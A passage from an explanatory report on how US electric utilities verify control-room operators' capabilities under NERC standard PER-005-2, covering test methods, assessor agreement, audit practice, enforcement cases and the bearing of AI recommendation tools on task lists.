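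If an operator is on leave until November and the verification deadline falls during her absence, the utility can reasonably argue that she isn't among the "applicable personnel" because it has assigned her no tasks. It needs records to support that argument, so it should formally take her off the affected tasks before the deadline, write down why, and verify her in November before she works a shift alone. If the tool is ready before her leave starts, the utility can test her early. Early testing isn't possible when an operator suddenly falls ill, so the method should require that anyone returning from a long absence be checked on whatever has changed.

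### When judging software is already part of the job

Two other NERC standards, TOP-010 and IRO-018, address the quality of what operators see on their screens. The first version of TOP-010 requires a Transmission Operator to have a procedure covering the quality of the analysis in its real-time assessments, and the first version of IRO-018 requires the same of a Reliability Coordinator. A real-time assessment evaluates the grid as it stands and as it would be after a likely failure, so it normally uses the state estimator and contingency analysis. The procedure must include criteria for evaluating the analysis, a way to indicate its quality, and actions for dealing with problems. A utility should confirm which versions of the standards are in force before it bases a task on them.

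Many of those actions will fall to whoever is at the desk. Suppose the invented utility's state estimator stops matching the measurements at 3 a.m. The operator has to notice the warning, find out whether a meter or the program is wrong, and check grid conditions by other means until someone fixes the problem. This real-time work clearly affects reliability, so it would be on the task list under most methods. A natural entry would be "Given an indication of poor analysis quality, confirm system conditions independently," and an operator verified on it has shown some ability to question the software's results.

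With an entry like that on its task list, the hypothetical utility would find it harder to claim that a recommendation tool changes nothing. The list would already include judging software output, and the tool adds another output to judge.

The two standards, however, cover the assessment of the grid's condition, not recommendations for what to do about it. In the example of the outdated figure, the state estimator correctly shows 430 MW and contingency analysis works properly, so an operator trained to watch the quality indicators would see no problem even though the proposed redispatch is wrong. A tool like NREL's eGridGPT tests its suggestions on a simulated copy of the grid. If a utility used those simulations in its real-time assessments, the quality procedure would have to cover them. Otherwise, it is up to the utility to apply similar checks to recommendations.

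### What NERC and FERC have said about AI in operations

NERC has discussed AI in the control room mostly as an opportunity. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the Department of Energy after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, focus on how AI could support reliability while the grid changes quickly.

More recently, regulators have also had to deal with electricity demand from AI. ReliabilityFirst, one of the Regional Entities, reports in its newsletter *State Energy Insights* (2025) that the commissioners opened FERC's annual reliability conference in October 2025 by discussing the risks from data centres and other large loads.

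FERC's July 2026 software conference dealt more directly with control-room work. Panellists were asked how real-time analytics, topology optimisation and digital twins (simulated copies of the grid) are changing how system operators find and use spare capacity. One scheduled talk described a tool that New York's grid operator is developing for use after the day-ahead market closes. When a shortage looks likely, the tool evaluates whether to commit additional slow-starting power plants or change existing schedules. According to FERC's summary, simulations indicated fewer shortfalls and lower costs. The agenda has no item on training operators to judge such tools, though that topic may fall outside the scope of a conference on market and planning efficiency.

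*2026 Summer Workshops* (2026), from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a technical association, lists a panel the same summer on trust in AI and whether AI standards would be beneficial. The speakers included a lead reliability coordinator from NERC and the head of system operations at CAISO.

Texas RE, the Regional Entity for most of Texas, rates AI as a moderate risk in its regional assessment, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a slide deck by its data analytics lead. Dziho describes AI as a tool, not a replacement for engineers or operators. He advises companies to have people review AI recommendations and to fit AI into existing NERC frameworks. The slides don't mention PER-005-2, but a company that followed this advice would have good reason to add reviewing AI recommendations to its task list.

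One of Dziho's own demonstrations shows why that entry needs careful wording. He trained a model to predict which connection points on a small test network were at risk of voltage problems. It labelled 38 of 45 points correctly, raised two false alarms among the 24 healthy points and missed five of the 21 at risk. Dziho presents this as a proof of concept based on a single snapshot of the network, so the error rates don't carry over to a commercial product. But someone who reviewed only the flagged points could have caught the two false alarms and would not have checked the five missed points. If the invented utility lists "evaluate an automated recommendation" as a task, it will also need an entry for cases where the tool should have made a recommendation but didn't.

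## How do utilities assess whether an operator can perform a task?

Once the invented utility has settled its task list, it has to check whether each of its 24 operators can perform the listed tasks. An assessor can have the operator perform the task on a simulator, ask her to walk through it at the console without operating anything, give her a written test, or watch her do it on shift. R3 allows records from any of these methods, so the choice depends on the task, the equipment and the hours available.

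### Choosing a method

PJM (2025) gives its member companies a procedure for verifying that an operator can perform a task, in its manual on training and certification. A qualified assessor can watch the operator perform the task successfully, either live or in simulation. Where that isn't feasible, the company can combine relevant training or a certificate with oral questioning, a check-off list, or "other means" of assuring the assessor that the operator can complete the task. PJM warns that its own certificate and NERC's can support a verification but aren't enough on their own. However, "other means" is broad enough that a company could follow this procedure without seeing the operator do the task.

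The Department of Energy's *Training Program Handbook* (1994), which NERC lists as a reference for PER-005-2, offers advice for nuclear facilities but sets no requirements. It favors having trainees perform the real task and suggests simulation where that isn't feasible. It cautions that a "best approximation" is not always adequate, and that trainees should actually perform the key portions of a task whenever conditions permit.

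The Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Design, Development, and Implementation of Examinations* (1997, since cancelled and archived) ranked four options for testing a trainee, who could perform a task, simulate it, observe someone else doing it, or discuss it. It called discussion the least desirable and reserved all three substitutes for cases where performing the task was not feasible, such as work in a high-radiation area. Utilities face a similar obstacle because they will not overload a real line to test a control room operator.

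There seems to be no published survey of how often utilities use each method. The closest source is NERC's *System Personnel Training Standard Drafting Team Meeting* (2007), which collects companies' comments on an early draft of the training standard. The drafting team asked whether every company should use a simulator for some drills. Ameren, a Midwestern utility, thought paper exercises were mostly a waste of time, but said a simulator of a company's own network takes about one full-time person to maintain. PJM thought a veteran trainer could do better with a well-designed paper exercise than with a generic or outdated simulator. These comments are nearly twenty years old and concern training, so they are weak evidence of how utilities verify operators today.

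Most companies probably use a mixture of methods to save time. If a simulator test takes 45 minutes of an assessor's time, the invented utility's 1,440 initial verifications would take 1,080 hours, or more than half a working year. In a comment in NERC's record, Northeast Utilities said that a typical list has over 300 tasks, which would mean more than 7,200 verifications for 24 operators. A utility can save time by testing several tasks in one exercise, as long as the assessor scores each task separately.

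### The simulator exercise

To simulate the overloaded line, the instructor loads a model of the network, lets the operator settle in, and trips the parallel line, which raises the flow to 430 MW. The instructor also plays everyone the operator might call, including power plant staff and the Reliability Coordinator.

Most of the work in assessing an operator is preparing the test. The Department of Energy recommends a written performance test that states any prerequisites, the conditions and standards, and the instructions for both trainee and evaluator. Ideally, the conditions match those of the real task. A test on handling an overload would include the usual displays, the correct ratings and some unrelated alarms. If the screen shows only one alarm, the evaluator won't learn whether the operator can pick out the important one.

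The simulator can record flows and the time of each command during the run. The assessor notes what the recording leaves out, such as whether the operator confirmed the reading, why she chose those plants, and whether anyone helped her. If a colleague supplied the answer, the run does not verify that she can perform the task herself.

The utility must also decide beforehand what counts as a pass. Suppose one operator picks the right pair of plants and gets the flow below 400 MW in 17 minutes. Another picks the wrong pair, sees the flow climb to 436 MW, reverses her instructions and gets below 400 MW in 19 minutes. Both meet the utility's 20-minute standard. The Department of Energy describes two ways to score such a test. The assessor can use a checklist of steps, which the trainee must usually follow without deviation, or can judge the result when the order of steps matters less. Both operators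 would pass if judged by result. The second would fail if the checklist made choosing the right plants an essential step, although her recovery also shows a useful skill.

A simulator exercise can show that an operator diagnosed and fixed a problem under time pressure, which no written test can do. It gives weaker evidence about vigilance, because the operator knows that she is being tested and that something is about to go wrong, whereas a real alarm might come five hours into a quiet night.

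Repeating the scenario can also give later crews an advantage. If the invented utility tests one crew a week for six weeks, the last crew may well have heard which line trips. The Department of Energy advises changing test content to prevent this. The instructor could trip a different line or make one of the usual plants unavailable, but then has to make sure the new version is about as difficult as the old one.

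### The walkthrough

In a walkthrough, the operator stands at the console, or in front of printed screens, and explains or mimes each step. The assessor first gives the operator a card describing the situation. For example, the card might say that the parallel line has tripped, the flow is 430 MW, and the emergency rating is 460 MW. The operator then points to the meter she would check, finds the procedure, and names the plants and the number of megawatts she would shift.

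The grid doesn't respond, so the assessor has to supply the response. For example, when the operator says she would check the meter at the other end of the line, the assessor tells her it reads 429 MW. These cues need a script, because a question like "Are you sure about that plant?" gives the answer away. The Department of Energy told instructors to read test questions exactly as written. It also wanted the correct answer printed beside each question, with space to record wrong answers. An assessor can script cues the same way.

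The operator must get every critical element right to pass. Under the 1997 guide, trainees had to demonstrate each critical element by the designated method, while testers could cover other elements by discussion or skip them. In an overload task, for example, choosing the plants would be a critical element, but filling in the log would not.

Some steps can be harder to pass in a walkthrough than in a simulator. If the operator says she would shift 60 MW, she has made an error, because that would reduce the flow on the line by only 60 × 0.3 = 18 MW, to 412 MW. In a simulator she would see the 412 MW and shift more, but in a walkthrough she gets no such feedback unless the assessor's script provides it.

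The method tests local knowledge well. It shows whether the operator can find the right display and knows which of this utility's plants relieve this line, and it takes perhaps 15 minutes and requires no simulator. But she learns of the overload from the card, so the assessor can't tell whether she would have noticed the alarm. He also learns little about her speed, since describing a telephone call takes less time than making one.

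### The written test

PJM's certification exam is a public example of a written test. PJM describes it as a validated multiple-choice exam that candidates take on a computer at a testing service. A working group helps keep it current, but PJM revises the exam periodically and maintains the task list continuously, so the two may not always match. A utility has the same problem if it changes a task and keeps relying on an old quiz.

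The Department of Energy chooses a test's format based on the verb in the learning objective. It uses performance tests for verbs such as "start" and "shut down", short answers for "recall" and "list", and multiple choice for "select". "Relieve a transmission overload" is closer to "shut down" than to "recall", so by this method the task as a whole needs a performance test. A written test can still cover parts of the task, such as listing the plants that relieve the line.

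At least three subject matter experts should review each question and agree on its meaning and correct answer. The department considers a test unrepresentative if half of the learning objectives require an understanding of principles but most of the questions ask for facts. For example, a quiz on the overloaded line could be unrepresentative if it asked only for the line's rating, the procedure's name and the plant's telephone number.

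A better question would list outages and four pairs of plants, and have the operator choose the pair that would relieve the line. Answering it takes some reasoning, although she still doesn't have to work out that redispatch is the remedy.

The assessor records a score, and the company sets the pass mark. Guessing can have a large effect on multiple-choice results. If a quiz has ten questions with four options each and a pass mark of seven, an operator who knows five answers and guesses the other five has a 37% chance of passing. Raising the pass mark to eight cuts that chance to about 10%.

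With a written test, everyone gets the same questions, two people marking the same paper should reach the same score, and the utility can test all 24 operators in a few sittings. A good score shows that an operator knows things the task requires, but she may still be slow to use that knowledge, or fail to recognise the situation when nobody has described it to her.

### Observation on shift

For an observation on shift, the assessor sits beside the operator during normal work and waits for the task to come up. When a real line overloads, the assessor records the conditions, the operator's actions, the time taken, the result and any help the operator received. The pass standard can be the same as on the simulator, but the assessor can't control the difficulty. One operator may face the full 430 MW, while another gets a line at 402 MW that drops below its limit without any action as demand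 falls.

If the operator hasn't yet qualified, someone must be ready to step in. PG&E's manual for apprentice transmission operators, included in *Letter Agreement No. R1-14-29-PGE* (2014), defines direct supervision as having a qualified person who can take immediate control. This protects the grid but makes the operator's ability harder to assess, because if the supervisor corrects a mistake before the operator notices it, nobody learns whether she would have caught it herself.

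The manual shows how a utility can combine methods, although it covers a two-year apprenticeship rather than verification under PER-005. PG&E divided the programme into four six-month steps. The first three each ended in a progression test of knowledge and skill with a time limit, which could include written and simulated parts. An apprentice who failed the same test twice left the programme. In the fourth step, apprentices instead had to demonstrate proficiency in all the job's tasks, including those specific to their area, before they could work a shift alone.

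Observation gives the most direct evidence of performance on the job, but only for tasks that arise. If the invented utility has one overload a month and one operator handles each, at most six of the 24 operators will handle one before a six-month deadline, and at least 18 will need to be assessed another way. Shift logs of earlier events may not be enough, because regulators have refused to accept daily logs as proof of verification.

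### A sample check sheet

PJM generally writes its tasks as a condition, an action and criteria, and a check sheet can follow the same order. The example below is for the invented utility, filled in after a simulator exercise.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Relieve a transmission overload |
| Operator and assessor | Operator 14; assessor 3, who gave no help |
| Date and method | 12 May; simulator of the utility's own network, operator working alone |
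| Conditions | Parallel line trips; flow 430 MW; normal rating 400 MW; emergency rating 460 MW; no other lines out |
| Software available | State estimator and contingency analysis on; redispatch recommendations off |
| Time limit | 20 minutes from the alarm |
| Required outcome | Flow below 400 MW, with no new overload and no unsafe loading after the next single failure |

| Step | Critical? | What the assessor must see | Result |
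|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the reading | Yes | Checks a second source before ordering any change | Done, minute 2 |
| Find the procedure | No | Opens the current version | Done, minute 3 |
| Choose the plants | Yes | Names the correct pair without a prompt | Done, minute 5 |
| Calculate the shift | Yes | States an amount large enough to clear the overload | 110 MW, minute 6 |
| Check other lines | Yes | Studies the proposed redispatch before calling either plant | Not done until minute 12 |
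| Order the redispatch | Yes | Gives each plant the right direction and amount | Done, minute 8 |
| Watch the flow and log the event | No | Confirms the final loading and completes the log | Done, minute 18 |

The operator got the flow down to 397 MW in 17 minutes without causing a new overload. A sheet that recorded only the result would have shown a pass, but the assessor recorded "not verified" because the operator ordered the redispatch before checking what it would do to other lines. On another day, the same order might have overloaded one of them.

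The software entry shows that this operator worked out the redispatch herself. PJM's examples of changes that trigger a new verification include new tools that affect whether a task is completed successfully. If a company records which tools were running during each verification, it can identify the verifications that such a change has made out of date.

The Department of Energy's *Performance Test Construction Checklist* (1997) begins with basic questions, including whether the test demands an appropriate level of skill and has a clearly stated purpose. This exercise is meant to determine whether the operator can relieve an overload without help. If the utility only wanted to find topics for next year's training, it could use a less strict evaluation sheet.

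According to NERC's 2007 record, an early draft of the training standard would have required companies to show which tasks each operator had mastered and where performance needed improvement. The New Mexico utility PNM said this was more detailed than necessary. Gainesville Regional Utilities, in Florida, said operators are either competent or not. The drafting team replaced the proposal with a requirement to assess each operator's competence on each assigned task.

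### Does the test measure the capability?

A test is valid to the extent that it measures what the company wants to know, in this case whether the operator can relieve an overload in the control room. One way to judge validity is to compare the test's content with the task. The quiz that asks for a telephone number matches the task poorly, and the simulator exercise matches it well. When testing the whole task isn't practical, the Department of Energy suggests concentrating on the elements that contain important decision points. For the overload, those include choosing the plants and checking the other lines.

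The department's review by three experts can show that a question is clear and has one correct answer, but not that it tests something important.

Stronger evidence would come from comparing operators' verification results with their later performance on shift. No one seems to have published such a comparison for PER-005, and it would be hard to make because serious events are rare and different operators face different ones. The case for simulator exercises over quizzes therefore rests mostly on how closely the exercises resemble the work. That argument is sensible, but a utility can't use it to estimate how many of its verified operators would fail in a real event.

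The invented utility could run its own comparison by giving all 24 operators both the quiz and the simulator exercise. If 23 passed the quiz and only 15 passed the exercise, at least eight operators would have passed the quiz but failed the exercise. Twenty-four people is a small sample, but a gap that large would be a good reason to stop using the quiz to verify this task.

Even a realistic exercise is only one attempt. Suppose an operator would handle this kind of overload correctly 70% of the time. If her results are independent, her chance of passing three different scenarios is 0.7³, or about 34%. An operator who succeeds 95% of the time would pass all three about 86% of the time. Three scenarios separate the two operators much better than one does, but they require three times as much testing. The Department of Energy recommends writing more test items for the most important or difficult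 tasks, and a utility could do the same with scenarios.

### Would two assessors agree?

Reliability in testing means consistency, so two assessors who watch the same operator should reach the same decision. Published figures for system operators again seem to be lacking, but a utility can measure how often its assessors agree by recording its exercises and having a second assessor score them without seeing the first assessor's scores.

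Suppose two assessors at the invented utility score all 24 operators, with these results:

| | Second assessor passes | Second assessor fails |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor passes | 20 | 2 |
| First assessor fails | 1 | 1 |

The two assessors agree on 21 of the 24 operators, or 87.5%, but assessors will often agree by chance when nearly everyone passes. The first passes 22 operators and the second passes 21. If they assigned those passes and fails at random, they would still agree about 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the assessors achieved. Here it is (0.875 − 0.8125) ÷ (1 − 0.8125) = 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The assessors failed four operators between them but agreed on only one of those fails, which is more informative than the 87.5% for a utility deciding who may run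 the desk alone.

Assessors can grade more consistently when the criteria describe actions they can observe. For example, they can see whether an operator "studies the proposed redispatch before calling either plant", but "considers other lines" leaves each assessor to decide what counts as considering. The Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Oral Examinations* (1997) includes one sample grading sheet for individual members of an examining board and another for the final grade. Separate sheets let members record their own judgement before they hear anyone else's.

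The choice of assessor also matters. PJM lets each member company designate its assessors and says they should be proficient in the tasks they assess. At PG&E, the 2014 manual allowed qualified operators, outage coordinators, engineers, dispatchers, instructors and supervisors to act as evaluators. A group that broad brings a lot of expertise, but an engineer and a shift supervisor may disagree about what good work looks like. Evaluators also need to know how to score a task, which is different from knowing how to do it. PG&E's *Training and Simulation Specialist Senior Assessment (TSSSA) Preparation Guide* describes a test for senior training specialists, with 50 multiple-choice questions covering adult education as well as grid operations. As with operators, a good score shows that trainers know the material, but not that they would score an exercise consistently.

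In a small control room, the assessor may also have a personal stake in the result. A supervisor who fails one of his own operators may have to cover her shifts until she passes a retest. He has probably worked with her for years and may give her credit for a step he didn't clearly see. The invented utility could reduce this pressure by exchanging assessors with a neighbouring company, though a visitor would need time to learn the local network.

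### How nuclear operators are examined

The closest comparison is nuclear power, where reactor operators also work in shifts at a console and rarely face the emergencies that matter most. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each operator using an examination manual called NUREG-1021. The plant's owner usually drafts the examination, but the NRC must approve it, and NRC examiners conduct the practical part.

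An applicant for a reactor operator's licence answers 75 multiple-choice questions and needs 80% to pass. The practical part includes simulator scenarios and walkthroughs of individual tasks. The simulator normally replicates the applicant's own plant. For the walkthroughs, examiners use "job performance measures", which specify the starting conditions, cues, steps and standard for each step, and identify which steps are critical. In the simulator scenarios, examiners rate applicants on abilities such as diagnosing events, using procedures and communicating. Licensed operators take a practical test every year and a written examination at least every two years.

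R3 is much less demanding than NRC testing because it requires no outside examiner and no regular retest. It is stricter in one respect, since it doesn't allow sampling, whereas NRC examiners test a sample of tasks and infer the rest. The hypothetical utility's 60 verifications per operator cover the whole task list, but if 50 of them are brief conversations, an NRC examiner's smaller sample may give a better picture of what an operator can do.

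Full nuclear-style examinations would be expensive for a utility with 24 operators, but the utility could copy one technique at almost no cost. Some job performance measures have an "alternate path", in which the usual method fails partway through and the applicant has to notice and find another. In a walkthrough of the overloaded line, the operator might call the usual plant and hear from the assessor that it is already at maximum output. The operator would then have to look for another pair of plants, which requires understanding the network rather than remembering one pair. The assessor could also have software give a wrong first suggestion, although a fair test of that kind needs more preparation than adding a line to a cue card.

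## What have audits and enforcement cases found?

Under NERC's instructions, an auditor checking R3 at the invented utility picks some of its 24 operators and some tasks, then reads the utility's records for them. The auditor will probably not watch any of the operators relieve an overload, so the audit assesses their skill only as far as the records show it. Three public cases under the previous version of the standard concerned an incomplete task list, the wrong kind of record and a missing training programme. No Regional Entity based its case on an operator who couldn't do the job.

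### What an auditor does with R3

NERC publishes an audit worksheet for each standard. The company uses it to explain how it complies and list its evidence, and the auditor uses it to record what they reviewed. The January 2014 version of NERC's *DRAFT Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet* predates FERC's approval of PER-005-2 by five months, so a company preparing for an audit should ask its Regional Entity for the current one. The worksheet isn't binding. NERC tells companies to treat it as a reference, and auditors may ask for evidence it doesn't list.

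For the basic duty in R3, the auditor samples people and tasks and reads the documents showing that the company verified those people at least once. If the auditor at the invented utility asked for Operator 14's record on relieving an overload and received the check sheet marked "not verified", the auditor would want a later sheet showing that the operator had passed.

For part 3.1, the company must say whether and when it has added or modified any task since it first made its list. The auditor can compare the current list with an older one and can also draw on existing knowledge of the company. For a sample of the changes, the auditor checks that the company verified its operators' capabilities within six months.

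Auditors who follow these instructions are more likely to catch added tasks than modified ones. NERC requests evidence on both, but it tells auditors to determine whether the company *added* tasks and to sample the additions. Added tasks are also easy to find by comparing the old and new task lists. If the invented utility installs its redispatch tool but leaves the entry "relieve a transmission overload" unchanged, the lists will match, and the auditor will have to learn about the tool some other way.

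In a note to auditors, NERC says that rewording an entry for clarity isn't a modification if it does not "affect the task performance or knowledge requirements". This also bears on whether a new tool modifies a task, because a tool that proposes actions changes what the operator needs to know. The note only describes what isn't a modification, so the utility could still argue that its task is the same, but the note makes that harder.

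Sampling keeps audits short but misses a good deal. Suppose the auditor picks six of the invented utility's 24 operators and ten of its 60 tasks, which covers 60 of 1,440 records, or about 4%. If one operator has no verifications at all, the auditor has a 25% chance of picking her. If eight operators each lack one verification, each on a different task, the auditor has about a 30% chance of finding any of the gaps, even though together they would amount to a Severe violation.

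Auditors are expected to check R3 more thoroughly where a failure would do the grid more harm. NERC allows anything from leaving R3 out of the audit to reading every operator's records. An earlier version of the *DRAFT Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet*, from October 2013, also told auditors to look harder at companies with less effective management practices, but NERC removed that from the R3 instructions in January. A small utility with no critical limits could therefore go through an audit without anyone reading its check sheets.

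AESO's *Alberta Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet* is much newer, dated 1 April 2026. It applies only in Alberta and covers the version of the standard in force there since December 2019, not the one due in 2029. However, it settles some points that NERC's draft leaves open.

| Point | NERC, January 2014 draft | AESO, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose records the auditor checks | A sample of people and tasks | Operators assigned to each task, with no mention of sampling |
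| Deadline for the first verification | None given | Before the operator performs the task independently, or before the standard took effect |
| Start of the six months | The modification or addition | The effective date of the modification or addition |
| Examples of evidence | Name, date and task | Name, date, task and supervisor's signature |
| Rewording for clarity | Not a modification | Not a modification |

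The deadline for the first verification matches the cautious reading of R3. The supervisor's signature is a small improvement on NERC's examples because it shows the auditor who judged the operator. Neither worksheet has the auditor ask how hard the test was.

### Whether the auditor judges the operator

Auditors interview people as well as reviewing documents. The *Compliance Audit Opening Presentation* from WECC, the Regional Entity for the western grid, lists interviews and site visits among the inputs to an audit, along with documents, the company's written account of how it complies, and its answers to requests for information. NERC's 2014 draft mentions interviews under R4 and R5 but not under R3. This omission does not rule them out, and interviews with operators contributed to the finding against Bonneville.

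Suppose an auditor asks one of the invented utility's operators how she would relieve an overload, and she names the wrong pair of plants. The utility has a signed check sheet saying that she can do this task. The auditor could argue that the utility never verified her capability, since she doesn't have it. But R3 sets no method or pass mark, so the utility could reply that she passed its test in March and may have forgotten since. A violation would be much easier to show if the sheet were missing.

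When WECC reports "No Finding" in an audit, it has reasonable assurance that the company complied with the requirement, but it hasn't concluded that the operators are good at their jobs. WECC can also record an "area of concern", which is a situation that could lead to a violation or a risk to the grid if nobody deals with it, or recommend an improvement. An auditor who thinks a ten-question quiz is a poor way to verify that an operator can handle overloads could do either without having to prove a violation.

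### Bonneville: tasks missing from the list

The Bonneville Power Administration runs about 15,000 circuit miles of transmission line and more than 200 substations in and around the Pacific Northwest. WECC audited it from 7 to 11 October 2013, six months after the duty to verify operators' capabilities took effect. *NERC Case Notes*, a set of enforcement case summaries by the law firm White & Case, reports that the auditors compared Bonneville's task list with the definition of a reliability-related task and interviewed its system operators. The auditors concluded that the operators were performing reliability-related tasks that weren't on the list, including some critical ones.

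WECC found that Bonneville had violated two requirements of PER-005-1. Its incomplete task list violated R1. It also violated R2, which at the time contained the duty to verify operators, because a company can't show that it has verified its operators on tasks it never listed. The summary doesn't mention any missing check sheet or poor performance by an operator.

This was stricter than companies might have expected from the drafting team's modest description of a task list's purpose. WECC also checked whether the list was complete, using the operators' own accounts.

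The same reasoning could cause trouble for the invented utility. Suppose its operators tell an auditor that when a line overloads, they first decide whether the tool's proposal makes sense. If the auditor considers this a separate reliability-related task and it isn't on the list, that one omission would reduce the number of fully verified operators from all 24 to zero, well inside the Severe range. The utility could reply that judging the proposal is a step in relieving an overload, which is on the list. Its case would be stronger if it had written that step down before the audit.

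WECC rated the violation a moderate risk. It considered the potential harm substantial because Bonneville's network is large, and found weak or no controls to prevent or detect such problems. In Bonneville's favour, its training had for years gone beyond the tasks on the list, and WECC knew of no actual harm. Bonneville had also failed, under another standard, to show that it had coordinated 633 changes to its protection systems with its neighbours.

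Bonneville paid no penalty, probably because it is a federal agency and a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that FERC could not fine federal agencies for breaking reliability standards. The lack of a penalty therefore doesn't mean that the violation was trivial. The violation lasted until 7 June 2017, more than three and a half years after the audit.

### Rochester: daily logs as proof

Rochester Public Utilities, which mostly serves one city in Minnesota, had 12 reliability-related tasks on its list when the Regional Entity MRO audited it. It had training records from its Reliability Coordinator's annual drill for four of them, all related to restoring the system after a blackout. It had no training records for the other eight and instead offered what it called "practical application" reports. According to White & Case, these were daily operator logs confirming that an operator had performed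 the task.

MRO did not accept the logs as evidence that Rochester had trained its operators or verified their capability to perform the tasks correctly. The utility had therefore violated both R1 and R2 of PER-005-1, and it paid $10,000.

A daily log records that an operator carried out a task, but it usually won't show whether she did it well or whether a colleague told her what to do. Rejecting a log as evidence can seem harsh at first, because NERC accepts quiz results, and carrying out a task on the real grid arguably shows more than passing a quiz about it. NERC also accepts a supervisor's check sheet showing a name, a date and a completed task, and a log may contain exactly that. The difference is that the supervisor filled in the check sheet to judge the operator.

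At the invented utility, a log entry might read "14:07, redispatch 110 MW; 14:24, line below 400 MW." The utility could make this a much better record by having an assessor review the event soon afterwards, compare the recorded flows and commands with the performance standard, ask the operator why she chose those plants, and sign and date the result. MRO's decision doesn't guarantee that an auditor would accept this, but it addresses the main weakness of Rochester's logs, which was that nobody had used them to assess anyone.

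The log kept by a recommendation tool would have the same weakness. If it shows that an operator accepted a 100 MW redispatch two minutes after the alarm, she may have spent those two minutes checking the proposal or talking on the phone. Two hundred entries like this would show that she uses the tool often, but not whether she would reject a bad proposal.

When MRO assessed the risk, it did treat the logs as a sign of some competence, since Rochester's operators had routinely performed the tasks without a reportable event. The network also had little effect on the grid outside the city and no Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits. MRO rated the risk as moderate. WECC had made a similar allowance for Bonneville's good training. In both cases, the operators' probable ability affected how serious the violation was, but not whether there was one.

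An uneventful record is reasonable evidence of capability for tasks that operators perform every week, but much weaker evidence for rare ones. If a tool is right 99 times out of 100, an operator who accepts all of its output will also have a long run of good results.

Rochester's list had 12 tasks, far fewer than the 300 or more that Northeast Utilities had called typical, but White & Case's summary mentions no objection to the list itself. Bonneville's list was a problem because it left out work its operators were doing. A utility with a simple network may be able to cover all its operators' work in a dozen tasks.

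### Associated Electric: operators nobody had counted

The largest of the three penalties went to Associated Electric Cooperative, which supplies power to 51 local cooperatives in Missouri, Iowa and Oklahoma. It agreed to pay $430,000 for six violations of five kinds of standard, without admitting or denying them. The PER-005 violation was a failure to set up a systematic training programme under R1. The Regional Entity, SERC, did not charge the company under the verification requirement.

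Six regional cooperatives, which sit between Associated Electric and the local cooperatives, had their own dispatch centres. NERC (2020) attributes the problem to a mismatch between how Associated Electric organised compliance and what these centres did. Agreements provided for the centres to operate transmission equipment as a Transmission Operator would. But Associated Electric maintained that it alone controlled these functions, and left the centres out of its compliance with the personnel standards. As a result, their staff did a Transmission Operator's work without the training that the standard requires. They also lacked NERC certificates, which was a separate violation.

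Their role went beyond the wording of the agreements. SERC also found that Associated Electric lacked the controls to stop one regional centre, KAMO's, from operating grid equipment without its approval.

An October 2016 audit report covers the lack of proper backup arrangements for the regional centres. Associated Electric self-reported the switching problem in March 2017, but did not report the certificate and training violations until 24 July 2019. By the time NERC filed its notice in September 2020, the company had certified that it had carried out its plan to fix the training, which included a task force to write a certification and training programme. It also had a new chief executive, chief compliance officer and NERC compliance manager.

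SERC rated the training violation a serious and substantial risk, higher than the moderate rating for Bonneville and Rochester, even though NERC's general risk factor is Medium for the duty to train and High for the duty to verify. SERC was assessing particular dispatch centres whose staff had neither certificates nor systematic training, whereas Bonneville's operators were well trained and Rochester's had performed their tasks for years.

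SERC set the $430,000 penalty for all six violations together, four of them serious, so it doesn't show what a training violation alone would cost. SERC also counted an earlier violation of the switching standard against the company, and considered that the company had reported three of the violations itself and agreed to settle.

It is also unclear why Bonneville faced a verification charge and Associated Electric did not. If the regional staff had no systematic training programme, probably no one had verified their ability to perform each task. SERC may have seen no point in adding a verification charge that followed from the training charge. A count of verification charges would leave out cases like Associated Electric's.

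The invented utility could make a similar mistake with its redispatch tool. Suppose a night engineer reviews the tool's proposals and sends the ones he approves straight to the power plants. The utility may list him as support staff, whom it has to train but whose capability it doesn't have to verify. But he would be directing the grid in real time, which is a system operator's job.

### What reaches the public

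These cases can't show how common verification failures are. White & Case list four entries under PER-005-1, the latest from 2020, but one belongs under PRC-005, a standard with a similar name. In that case, DTE Electric had failed to maintain and test relays at generators on the site of its Fermi nuclear plant, and the PER-005 label looks like a mistake. Two of the other three cases involve the duty to verify. None of the three involves the current version of the standard, and none was based on a missed six-month deadline, although WECC did note that Bonneville's incomplete list made it impossible to verify operators on new or modified tasks.

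Less serious cases get much less space. NERC's *Spreadsheet Notice of Penalty Consolidated Spreadsheet* (2019) lists each violation in a row with the standard, risk factor, severity level, dates, how it was discovered and a short description. One entry shows a $0 penalty for the City of Niles Light Department. In another case in the spreadsheet, ReliabilityFirst chose a settlement over a lighter procedure called Find, Fix, Track because the violations had lasted a long time and it wanted to send a message. How much detail the public gets therefore depends partly on how the Regional Entity decides to handle a case.

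Even a full notice can give little detail. The main text of the Associated Electric notice covers each violation in a few sentences and cites the settlement agreement for the facts. It doesn't include the number of dispatchers who lacked training or the tasks they were performing.

*Letter to Senate Energy Committee* (michaelmabee.info, 2019), written by a campaigner for grid security, quotes the federal rule that keeps an alleged violation confidential until NERC files a notice of penalty or the company admits the violation. The letter argues that secrecy weakens the incentive to comply, because a company can expect a private settlement, a small fine and no publicity. The complaint is mainly about cybersecurity, where NERC (2017), for example, withheld the name of a company that received a $500,000 penalty for violating the standards. It has less force for the three training cases, in which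 the companies are all named, but it still applies to any case that ends before a notice is filed.

WECC treats all the information it collects during an audit as confidential, and shares the final report with NERC and FERC. If one utility passed its R3 audit with demanding simulator exercises and another with a short quiz, outsiders couldn't compare them. The public cases therefore mostly involve companies that couldn't produce adequate lists, programmes or documents. A company with complete paperwork and weak tests is unlikely to appear among them.

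### Automated advice

None of the three cases concerns an operator's judgement of automated advice. Three cases are too few to rule out such a finding among NERC's brief spreadsheet entries, but an auditor following the published instructions would have little reason to make one. NERC's audit instructions for R3 contain no question about abnormal automation, although the 2003 blackout investigators, as FERC recounted, advised training operators on it. The auditor checks records for the tasks on the company's list, so the subject comes up only if the company has listed it or operators mention it in an interview, as Bonneville's operators did with their unlisted tasks.

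The violations in these cases date from 2013 to 2019, before control rooms had tools based on large language models. FERC closed the Bonneville case on 31 October 2018, five years after the audit. At that pace, if an auditor objected in 2026 to how a utility had verified its operators on a new recommendation tool, the public would read about it in 2031.

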